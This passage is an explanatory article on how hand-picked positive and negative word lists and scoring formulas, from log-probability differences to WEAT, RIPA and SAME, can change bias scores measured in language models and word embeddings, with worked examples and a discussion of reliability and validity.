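# How hand-picked evaluative word lists shape bias scores read from language model logits

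## How a list of words becomes a bias score

An evaluative word list is a set of words that express a positive judgement, such as *good*, *wonderful* and *honest*, or a negative one, such as *bad*, *awful* and *dishonest*. Researchers use pairs of these lists to measure bias in language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next. The researcher picks a target to evaluate, such as a group, a name or a text, and compares how strongly the model links it to the words on each list. If the positive words are more likely to follow one group's name than another's, the difference serves as a bias score. The method takes few resources, produces a numerical score, and doesn't require anyone to read and rate what the model writes.

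Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort bias measures into three families, based on the text a model produces, its internal representations of words, or the probabilities it gives to words. Word lists appear in all three. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, write that bias measurement "almost always" relies on them. They re-ran an earlier study whose main warning was that the words on a list can carry biases of their own. These lists have no settled name; "seed set", "lexicon", "attribute set" and "anchor set" all mean much the same thing.

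Whoever builds a bias score chooses the words and the formula that turns them into a number. Either choice can change which group gets the better score, as simple arithmetic shows.

### From next-token prediction to a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are either whole words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For a token $w$ with logit $z_w$,

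$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary to show how logits become probabilities. The logits are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

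Bias scores mostly use the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, which has a simple relation to the logit:

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log Z.$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 2.01, so *all* has a log-probability of 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81 (all logarithms here are natural). A single logit means little on its own because logits have no fixed zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit would leave the output unchanged. Differences between logits are meaningful, and they are the same in log-probabilities. *All* is 0.3 higher than *the* on both scales.

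That gap is already enough for a crude measure of sentiment. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of *positive* as the next token with that of *negative*. A word-list score does the same with several words on each side. The researcher writes a template, a fixed sentence such as "People from ___ are", inserts the target, and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. With $P$ for the positive list, $N$ for the negative list and $t$ for the target, the score is

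$$S(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{w \in P} \log p(w \mid t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} \log p(w \mid t),$$

the mean log-probability of the positive words minus that of the negative words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, uses exactly this formula to measure how good or bad news shifts a model's response. The study admits only words that the model treats as a single token, since a word in several pieces has no single next-token probability, and it warns that a different set of words can produce different scores.

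A few years earlier, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had models complete short invented film reviews in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They compared the logits of positive completions such as *great* with those of negative ones such as *terrible*, choosing these words from among the most common completions. Other experiments in the paper compare *excited* with *nervous*, *good* with *bad*, or the label *Positive* with the label *Negative*. Each comparison suits its own prompt well enough, but they are four different measures.

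Many papers report a "logit gap" but compute it from log-probabilities. For this formula, the two are equal. Each word's log-probability is its logit minus $\log Z$, so the positive mean and the negative mean each contain one $-\log Z$, which cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The score is therefore the mean logit of the positive words minus the mean logit of the negative words. The cancellation depends on taking means. With ten positive words and six negative ones, a difference of sums would leave $-4 \log Z$ in the score, and $Z$ changes with every prompt.

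Anything else that raises or lowers the logits of all the listed words by the same amount also cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a main advantage of logit differences. Comparing *Mary* with *John* as the next word, for example, doesn't depend on how likely the next word is to be a name. Similarly, a word-list score doesn't depend on how likely the model is to produce any evaluative word. But the difference can rise either because *good* became more likely or because *bad* became less likely, and it also changes when an intervention merely damages the model and flattens its predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the values for individual words, which few bias papers print.

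### Four words and two winners

Suppose a template gives the following next-token probabilities for two groups. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| wonderful | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| bad | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| awful | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Which group does the model rate more highly? Here are three defensible ways of scoring it.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Higher |
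|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probabilities, all four words | 0.35 | 0.90 | B |
| *Good* against *bad* only | 1.39 | 1.10 | A |
| Log of summed probabilities, all four words | 1.23 | 1.07 | A |

The word probabilities are the same in every row. The first row uses the standard formula. The second uses the same formula but drops two words. The third keeps all four words but sums the probabilities on each side before taking the logarithm, so A's score is log(0.041 / 0.012).

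B scores higher on the log scale because logarithms measure ratios. From A to B, *wonderful* doubles and *awful* halves, and each change is worth 0.69 on the log scale. *Good* falls from 0.040 to 0.030, a change of only 0.29. With two words on each side, every word has a weight of one half, so B gains 0.35 twice, loses 0.14, and ends up 0.55 ahead. In terms of probability, however, the two rare words change by only 0.001 each while *good* changes by 0.010, so a score that sums probabilities mostly follows the most common word. *Wonderful* makes up about 2% of A's positive total and 6% of B's, so removing it would have little effect on either summed score.

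Researchers also disagree about whether to use probabilities or logit differences in interpretability research, which studies how models compute their outputs, often by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because the parts of a model add to logits. Adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) show that the choice of metric can change the result. They used a ratio to measure how strongly the last token of a sentence's subject stands out. With one way of corrupting the input, the ratio was 4.33 for probabilities and 1.22 for logit differences. With another, it was 1.74 and 0.77, on opposite sides of 1.

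*Beyond Patching* (2026) sums probabilities when the right answer is a set of tokens, such as any two-digit year later than a given one, and subtracts the total for the years that are too early. It reports probability differences where raw logits could mislead, for example when neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary take some of the probability. Summing seems plainly right in the year example, since any later year is a correct answer. It is harder to justify for evaluative words, because *wonderful* is stronger praise than *good* and the two aren't interchangeable.

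*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how words for the same idea, such as *computer* and *PC*, compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct answer can look unlikely merely because it has synonyms. If a model moves probability from *good* to *great* after a group's name, a score based on a list with only *good* will show lower esteem for that group. Summing the listed words' probabilities corrects this only if both words are on the list. Some studies rescale these probabilities to add up to one before scoring, which has its own side effects.

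A limit on what a company's interface returns can accidentally change which side wins. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) scores models on a moral questionnaire from the probabilities of the digits 0 to 5. The commercial services it queried return log-probabilities instead of logits, which is harmless for the reason already given. But OpenAI's interface lists only the twenty most likely tokens, and when a digit was missing, the study gave it the lowest log-probability on that list. If the same rule is applied to the four-word example, and *wonderful* and *awful* are both missing from the list, they receive identical values and cancel. The winner then changes again, with A leading by 0.69 to 0.55.

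### Word base rates

In the example *good* is 40 times as probable as *wonderful* after one group's name and 15 times as probable after the other's. Most of that is a fact about English. A word base rate is how probable a model finds a word whatever the target, and it helps to write it out as a separate term:

$$\log p(w \mid t) = b(w) + c(t) + a(w,t).$$

Here $b(w)$ is the base rate of the word. The target effect $c(t)$ raises or lowers all the words by the same amount after a given target, and it includes $\log Z$. The remaining term, $a(w,t)$, is the association between the word and the target. Only this term could count as an attitude, but it may not be one, because it also includes any other link between the two, such as appearing in the same set phrase.

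Put this into the score and $c(t)$ cancels between the two lists. The base rates do not:

$$S(t) = \left(\bar b_P - \bar b_N\right) + \left(\bar a_P(t) - \bar a_N(t)\right),$$

where a bar means the average over a list. The first bracket belongs to the lists and has nothing to do with the target. Compare two targets on the same words, however, and it appears in both scores and drops out of $S(A) - S(B)$. Yang and colleagues describe a measure that works this way one word at a time: the logarithm of a word's probability given one group's keywords over its probability given another's.

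Whether a single group's score is above or below zero depends on the choice of words, so A's score of 0.35 does not show that the model is favourable towards group A. Replacing *awful* with *wrong*, a more common negative word with a probability of 0.020 for both groups, lowers A's score to −0.80 and B's to −0.60. B still scores higher than A, but both scores have gone from positive to negative without any change to the model.

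One remedy is to estimate the base rate and subtract it. Holtzman and colleagues reweight each answer by how likely it was beforehand within the task, and Yang and colleagues describe a version that compares the filled template with one in which the informative word is blank. Both methods need a neutral prompt, but no single prompt is uniquely neutral. "People are" and "They are" will give somewhat different base rates, and therefore different zero points.

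Part of the base rate cancels when two targets are compared. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) traced some of the base rate in BERT and GPT-2 to a bias parameter near the output that makes frequent words more probable and rare ones less so. Because this parameter is the same for every input, its contribution cancels completely.

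Other work suggests that the pull of common words varies with the prompt. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families and found that a model's prediction splits approximately into two factors,

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto f(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w),$$

where $f(w)$ is the word's frequency in the training text, $L(w)$ is what the context contributes, and the exponent $\lambda$ says how heavily the prediction leans on frequency. The exponent moves. It grew as they made a prompt vaguer, from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". It stayed high when they shuffled the words of a passage, and when they spliced one article onto another it jumped at the join and then sank again. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had reported a compatible pattern: the less confident the model,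 the closer its predictions lie to plain token frequencies.

For a comparison of two targets this leaves a remainder,

$$(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\left(\overline{\log f}_P - \overline{\log f}_N\right).$$

Suppose the positive words are typically three times as common as the negative ones, which makes the second bracket 1.10. Suppose also that group B appears often in the model's training data and group A rarely, so that $\lambda$ is 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A. A then scores 0.22 higher than B, even though the two groups do not differ in association. If the negative words were three times as common instead, A would score 0.22 lower than B, and its rarity in the training data would look like a negative association.

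These exponents are invented. Liu and colleagues varied places and running text, not names of social groups, so the size of the effect in a real bias test is unknown. It could still matter, because they found $\lambda$ highest at the start of a passage, and a bias template is often a single short sentence. $\lambda$ also tended to be lower in larger models, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was negative, meaning the model suppressed common words. If a bias score shrinks from a small model to a large one, some of the change may therefore come from the difference in $\lambda$. Matching the word lists by frequency would make the second bracket zero for any $\lambda$, but this requires knowing the frequencies. For most models, outsiders can only approximate them, as Liu and colleagues did by using one public collection of text for every model.

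### The same lists in geometric form

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, arranged so that words with similar uses lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Tigges and colleagues used it to check whether five methods of locating sentiment inside GPT-2 had found the same direction. The similarity between any two methods' directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction never scored above 0.03 with any of them. The Word Embedding Association Test of 2017, the ancestor of most word-list scores, compares embeddings by cosine similarity, whereas later methods use log-probabilities.

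The two approaches are closer relatives than they look. As course notes from Calvin University put it, a logit is the dot product of a word's embedding with a vector that stands for the context. Write $h$ for the context vector and $e_w$ for the embedding of a word, and the mean-logit score becomes

$$S = h \cdot \left(\bar e_P - \bar e_N\right).$$

The word lists affect the score only through the difference between their average embeddings, which is a single direction. Adding or dropping a word changes that direction slightly. Liu and colleagues found that word frequency is also a direction in the embedding space. If two lists differ in average frequency, the difference between their average embeddings will therefore usually point partly along the frequency direction, and the score will also measure frequency.

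### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and social scientists were measuring things they could not observe directly long before language models existed. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can observe, such as income. Each such inference rests on assumptions. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, treat bias in language models the same way, as an unobservable quantity that a word-list score measures imperfectly. They caution that a score twice as high does not necessarily mean twice as much bias.

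Reliability is whether a measure gives the same answer when incidental things change. Jacobs and Wallach note that if a person's height differs by several inches from one day to the next, something is wrong with the procedure, perhaps because the person wore shoes on only one of the days. This kind of consistency is called test-retest reliability. It is nearly worthless as evidence for a fixed model and prompt, since the same computation gives the same numbers. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest retraining the model from a different random start or on different text. What they call parallel-form reliability is more informative for word lists. Just as two memory tests with different words should rank people alike, two lists of equally reasonable evaluative words should rank groups alike. Removing *wonderful* and *awful* from the lists is enough to make the four-word example fail this test.

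Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of a test agree with one another. A test can easily have too much of it. A test made of copies of one question would be perfectly consistent, and a positive list of *good*, *great* and *nice* is fairly similar to such a test.

A measure is valid if it captures what its users say it captures. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into several kinds. Three of these matter most for word lists.

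A measure has content validity if it covers every part of the concept it is meant to measure. Income alone captures only part of socioeconomic status, so an artist with a fortune but hardly any earnings would score far too low. Similarly, a list built from *good* and *bad* may capture general approval while missing a stereotype that a group is likeable but incompetent.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, established measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teaching quality that gave a low score to a schoolteacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement can also be misleading, because two measures may share a flaw. Risk scores that count arrests as crimes will tend to agree with one another, and so will bias scores from two word lists with the same imbalance of common and rare words.

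A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things it should be related to, as height roughly predicts weight. For a bias score, the natural test is whether a model that scores one group lower on a word list also treats that group's members worse when it ranks job applicants or answers their questions. A score could be perfectly repeatable and remain stable under every change of word list, yet still fail this test.

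## The Word Embedding Association Test and its pleasant and unpleasant words

Psychologists compiled the best-known evaluative word lists for people to sort, almost twenty years before anyone tried them on a model. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how fast people put words into categories. A participant might press one key for flowers and pleasant words, and another for insects and unpleasant words. Then the pairing switches, and insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people slow down, and psychologists use the size of the slowdown to measure how closely people associate the paired categories.

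The effect size in the Implicit Association Test is the difference between the two mean response times, on a log scale, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size was 1.35 in an experiment with 32 participants that compared flowers and insects. In another experiment, 26 participants found European American first names easier to pair with pleasant words than African American ones, with an effect size of 1.17.

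In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan looked for the same associations in word embeddings. They kept the psychologists' words but replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT starts with one target word $w$, a list $A$ of pleasant words and a list $B$ of unpleasant ones. The association of $w$ is its mean cosine similarity to the first list minus its mean cosine similarity to the second:

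$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b).$$

A positive value means that the word lies closer to the pleasant list. The next step compares two equally large sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects. The effect size is the difference between their mean associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations of all the targets together. With $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ for the two means and $\sigma$ for that standard deviation,

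$$d = \frac{\bar s_X - \bar s_Y}{\sigma}.$$

The WEAT effect size always lies between −2 and 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in a footnote in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the WEAT paper.

The final step is a permutation test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the result. The test pools the targets, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and calculates the difference between the halves' total associations for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose difference exceeds the real one. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 splits. The paper's text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets and keeps the pleasant and unpleasant lists fixed. A tiny p-value is therefore evidence that these names differ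 on these lists, but not that they would differ on another pair of lists.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on two public embeddings: GloVe, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and word2vec, trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Seven of the ten tests showed the pattern.

| Targets | Lists | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
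| Instruments, weapons | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a résumé study | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same résumé names | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | 8 career, 8 family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
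| Young, old people's names | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The résumé names come from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 applications that differed only in the candidate's name. Applications with European American names received 50% more interview offers.

Every GloVe score has the same sign as the human result, but the sizes vary between embeddings. The first set of racial names scores 1.41 in GloVe and 0.58 in word2vec, and the age effect vanishes in word2vec, where many of the names are rare (a later section covers name frequency). The columns for people and embeddings can't be compared directly, because an IAT effect size divides by variation among people and a WEAT effect size divides by variation among words. For career and family, GloVe scores 1.81 and the 38,797 people tested scored 0.72, but this doesn't mean GloVe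 is two and a half times as prejudiced as they are.

### What is on the lists

The 25 pleasant words include *love*, *peace* and *happy*, but also *diamond*, *diploma* and *vacation*. In the tests of racial names, the 25 unpleasant words include *ugly*, *rotten* and *vomit*, but also *murder*, *assault*, *jail*, *poverty* and *divorce*. Most of these words name things that people like or dislike, and few are judgements.

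The other associations of a word like *jail* matter little in an Implicit Association Test. A participant only has to recognise the word as unpleasant and press the right key, and the test measures the pairing between a group and the category "unpleasant". A word embedding has no such category and reflects only the contexts in which each word appears. If web text often mentions a group alongside jails and poverty, that group's names will lie closer to *jail* and *poverty*, and this will count as unpleasantness in the score. The score would shift in the same direction whether the text expressed open dislike, repeated a stereotype about crime or reported on unequal sentencing. Similarly, the pleasant words *diploma* and *vacation* could bring differences in social class into the score.

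Two rows of the table allow a similar comparison, though Caliskan and colleagues did not rerun the test with only these words removed. The shorter lists, from a later IAT study, set *joy, love, peace, wonderful, pleasure, friend, laughter* and *happy* against *agony, terrible, horrible, nasty, evil, war, awful* and *failure*, with no words about crime or poverty. With the same résumé names, the effect size falls from 1.50 to 1.28 in GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 in word2vec. European American names are still more strongly associated with the pleasant words, so the crime and class words cannot be the whole explanation. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from removing them, because the two pairs of lists also differ in length and probably in word frequency.

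*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the IAT words with a third, larger pair of lists from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. It again found European American names more pleasant, but found no clear difference between men's and women's names in positive and negative emotion. In the terms of the previous section, the direction of the finding about race has some parallel-form reliability, but its size has much less.

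There is a good case for borrowing lists from psychology. The words had already revealed associations in people, and because Caliskan and colleagues took every list from published studies, they had little room to pick words that would give a striking answer. The flower test also has a known right answer, which WEAT found. A related score, using lists of male and female words, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in 50 American occupations. This result supports the cosine method more than it supports the pleasant and unpleasant words, which the score did not use. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generated association tests automatically, without hand-picked lists, and crowd workers confirmed that the biases it found largely matched human stereotypes.

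WEAT results that agree with the IAT can still be ambiguous. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that a WEAT score mixes implicit and explicit bias, because people express deliberate opinions in their writing as well as revealing unconscious ones. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes studies of this kind for usually relying on small word lists and often including no neutral words for comparison. Without neutral words, it is hard to know whether a group's association with *jail* is stronger than that of any ordinary word for people.

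The WEAT word lists differ slightly between tests. Two of the 25 unpleasant words are *agony* and *prison* in the flower test but *bomb* and *evil* in the racial-name tests. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) reuse the lists on next-token scores and warn that the choice of words directly affects the result. Their appendix prints the flower version for the racial names too, so *prison* is among the unpleasant words listed for that comparison.

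### How an unbiased word gets a score

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found a more basic problem in the formula. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as *male* and *female* if its co-occurrence statistic in the training text is the same for both. If an embedding from either of the two methods above reproduces those statistics exactly, an unbiased word's vector has the same dot product with the vectors of both words in the pair.

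WEAT doesn't use the dot product, however. It uses the cosine, which also divides by the lengths of the vectors. Take one word $x$ on the first list and one word $y$ on the second, and let the unbiased target $w$ have the dot product $k$ with both. Then

$$\cos(w,x) - \cos(w,y) = \frac{k}{\lVert w \rVert}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert} - \frac{1}{\lVert y \rVert}\right).$$

Earlier work found that the squared length of a word's vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency. If $x$ and $y$ are not equally common, their vectors differ in length, so the bracketed term is not zero and an unbiased word gets a nonzero bias score.

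The log-probability score in the previous section adds word base rates, so comparing two targets on the same lists cancels them. Here frequency multiplies the target's own term, so it may not cancel. Suppose the lengths of $x$ and $y$ are 4 and 5, and $k/\lVert w \rVert$ is 1 for one target and 0.5 for another. The two targets score 0.05 and 0.025, so WEAT gives a difference between them even though both are unbiased.

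Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because *man* and *woman*, or *boy* and *girl*, are about equally common. Pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. *Family*, *health* and *love* are much more common than *vomit*, *stink* and *pollute*, although the unpleasant list also includes *death* and *kill*. The proof covers only one word on each side and assumes a perfect embedding, so it shows that the error can occur but not how large it would be for two lists of 25 words.

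### Door, curtain and the choice of words

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that researchers can choose attribute words that produce the result they want. Their examples compare the gender associations of ordinary nouns.

| Targets | Attribute words | Difference in association | Effect size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | *door* is more male |
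| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | *door* is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | *dog* is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | *dog* is more female |
| bowtie, corsage | masculine, feminine | 0.017 | 2.0 | *bowtie* is more male |
| bowtie, corsage | girly, masculine | 0.054 | 2.0 | *bowtie* is more female |

Every effect size is at the maximum, even where the difference is 0.001, because there is only one target on each side. If the two associations are $p$ and $q$, the numerator is $p - q$ and the standard deviation is $|p - q|/2$, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. The paper describes the associations in the table as highly significant, with p-values of 0.0, but two words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value is always either 0 or 0.5, depending on the order of the words.

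In practice, nobody runs WEAT on a single pair of nouns, and the smallest target sets in the 2017 paper had six words, so the effect sizes and p-values in the table are weak evidence about published tests. The reversals are more serious, because *masculine* and *feminine* seem as reasonable a way to mark gender as *man* and *woman*, yet the two pairs give opposite results for *door* whichever formula is used. Longer lists average over such differences, which helps if the individual words bias the score in different directions, but not if they all bias it the same way.

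### RIPA

As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It works from ordered pairs of words. Subtract the second vector in each pair from the first, and take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Scale this direction to length 1 and call it $b$. The score of a word is the dot product

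$$\beta(w;b) = w \cdot b.$$

Because RIPA doesn't divide by the lengths of the attribute words one at a time, it gives an unbiased word a score of zero even if one member of the pair is much more common than the other. For word2vec's training method and a single pair, the score is, under the same assumption of a perfect embedding, a constant times

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)},$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability of finding $w$ near $x$ in the training text. This lets a researcher compare a word's association in the embedding with its association in the text. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, *nurse* went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding (negative means female). Across 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association hardly changed. Much of the stereotype in *nurse* therefore came from the embedding method, which a WEAT score alone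 could not have revealed.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that RIPA is robust to the choice of pairs, so that *king* and *queen* would work nearly as well as *man* and *woman*. This requires the pairs to have roughly the same difference vector, but the vectors for gender pairs often differ substantially, as the next section describes. Evaluative words are an even harder case because some have no obvious partner. *Pleasant* pairs naturally with *unpleasant*, but pairing *rainbow* and *diploma* with *vomit* and *jail* would be arbitrary. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested RIPA only on gender.

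"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations", which introduced RIPA, deliberately omits a significance test for it. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, and the embedding alone doesn't show this. The paper treats WEAT's p-values as misleading for the same reason.

### An effect size measured against its own words

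WEAT's effect size depends on the spread of the target words' associations as well as the difference between the two groups' means. If two flowers have associations of 0.11 and 0.10 and two insects have 0.09 and 0.08, the means differ by 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.011, and the effect size is 1.79. Dividing all four associations by ten doesn't change the effect size. Neither does subtracting 0.2 from each, even though all four words are then closer to the unpleasant list than to the pleasant one.

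A large effect size means that the two groups of words barely overlap, but the gap between them may still be narrow, and both groups may be far from the pleasant words in absolute terms. A researcher could raise the score by dropping unusual names from each group, because less variation within the groups makes the denominator smaller. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reports a related case in the language model DistilBERT. Stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly separated in a small selection of job titles and closer together in a larger one, yet the larger selection gave a higher effect size.

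The usual thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which Hodel and colleagues still quote for their own version of the score, are a poor guide here. If there are $m$ targets on each side and someone divides them between the sides at random, the effect size averages zero and has a standard deviation of exactly

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2m-1}}.$$

Across random splits of the names, the effect size has a standard deviation of 0.52 with eight names a side, so an ordinary random split can produce a "medium" effect. The standard deviation is 0.25 with 32 names a side and 2 with one word a side, as in the door-and-curtain result. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. The WEAT scores for racial names in GloVe are far outside the range of random splits, while the word2vec score of 0.58 is a little over two standard deviations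 from zero.

### What the proofs on cosine scores add

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT can report bias where there is none, and Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) proved in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that it can also miss bias. The two groups define bias differently. Schröder and colleagues call a target biased if its mean cosine similarity to one list is higher than to the other, and a set of targets biased if any member is. They defend using cosine similarity because applications such as document clustering use it directly. Under their definition, the association $s(w,A,B)$ of a single word is zero exactly when the word is unbiased, and the frequency problem disappears because bias is defined by cosine similarity.

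The effect size can be zero even when individual words have strong associations. If $X$ and $Y$ each contain two words, and each word in $X$ has the same association as a different word in $Y$, the group means are equal and the effect size is zero. If all four words have exactly the same association, the standard deviation is also zero, so the effect size is undefined for a perfectly unbiased set of words.

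WEAT compares two groups, so a model that put all names equally close to the unpleasant words would show no difference between the groups. That result is correct if the question is whether the model treats the groups unequally, but a score near zero doesn't show that the model is free of negative associations.

In the 2021 paper's example, the language model BERT gave an effect size of 1.73 when *footballer* and *bishop* were compared with *hairdresser* and *sociologist* on male and female words. Replacing *sociologist* with *nurse* lowered it to −0.09. The sign can only flip if *nurse* lay closer to the male words than *footballer* and *bishop* did, so one word that leaned strongly in the unexpected direction cancelled the whole difference. Schröder and colleagues instead present the result as a score that falls when the stereotype gets stronger.

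The raw association $s(w,A,B)$ avoids the standard deviation, but Schröder and colleagues proved in 2024 that its size is not comparable between embeddings. Scale each listed word's vector to length 1, and write $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ for the averages of the two lists. Then

$$s(w,A,B) = \cos(w, \hat a - \hat b)\,\lVert \hat a - \hat b \rVert.$$

The largest possible score is $\lVert \hat a - \hat b \rVert$, which depends only on how far apart an embedding places the two lists. A score of 0.1 could be close to the maximum in one model and a small fraction of it in another. The same is true of two pairs of lists in one model, such as the 25-word and 8-word versions above. Schröder and colleagues measured this distance for 25 pairs of gender words in ten models and found values from 0.198 to 5.206. Averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the researchers seem not to have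 scaled their vectors to length 1. Their range probably exaggerates how much the maximum varies, but the proof doesn't depend on these measurements.

Schröder and colleagues proposed a score called SAME as a remedy in 2021. It divides the association by $\lVert \hat a - \hat b \rVert$, which leaves $\cos(w, \hat a - \hat b)$, a number between −1 and 1 for any pair of lists. It then averages the absolute values over all the targets, so opposite leanings no longer cancel. A variant keeps the sign to measure whether the targets lean one way on average.

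To compare the scores, Schröder and colleagues trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences in which they controlled how often each of 258 occupations appeared with a male or female pronoun. They then recomputed each score on random halves of the occupations. WEAT changed by about 4% of its range on average, and SAME by about 0.16%. MAC, which averages the distances between targets and attribute words, was the most stable, changing by 0.10%. But MAC was also one of the least valid scores. For single words, it had almost no correlation with the bias trained into the models, and Schröder and colleagues advise against using it.

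That experiment halved the targets and kept the gender words fixed, so it doesn't test the effect of changing the attribute lists. SAME removes the effect of how far apart the two lists are, but it still measures bias along the single direction from one list's average to the other's. If *jail* and *poverty* shift that direction towards crime and class, the shift will affect SAME scores as much as WEAT scores. Dropping the sign also means that the small cosines almost every word has with any direction add up instead of averaging out, and that the result no longer shows which group the model favours.

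## Gender word pairs that disagree with one another

Schröder and colleagues varied the occupations in their BERT experiment and kept the gender words fixed. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, had earlier changed the gender words while using a fixed list of 320 professions. Gender should be an easy case because *she* and *he* are clear opposites, so if gender words give conflicting scores, evaluative words are unlikely to give more consistent ones.

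### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Zhang and colleagues used the Google News embedding and ten standard pairs, including pronouns (*she/he*), general nouns (*woman/man*), family words (*mother/father*), the slang pair *gal/guy* and one pair of first names, *Mary/John*. They scored each profession with the WEAT association (one word on each list), RIPA and a neighbourhood score. The neighbourhood score takes the 100 gender-neutral words closest to the profession and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

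Their main example is *professor*, which they scored with all ten pairs in four forms (*professor*, *professors*, *Professor* and *PROFESSOR*), giving 40 scores for each method. Both the direction and the size of the bias depend heavily on the pair, and the four forms behave differently. *Surgeon* is just as unstable. Its RIPA score is male with *she/he* and female with *woman/man*. With *she/he*, the WEAT association is male for *surgeon* but female for *surgeons*.

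To measure this across all the professions, Zhang and colleagues treated each pair as an annotator who labels every profession male or female. They then computed kappa, which measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

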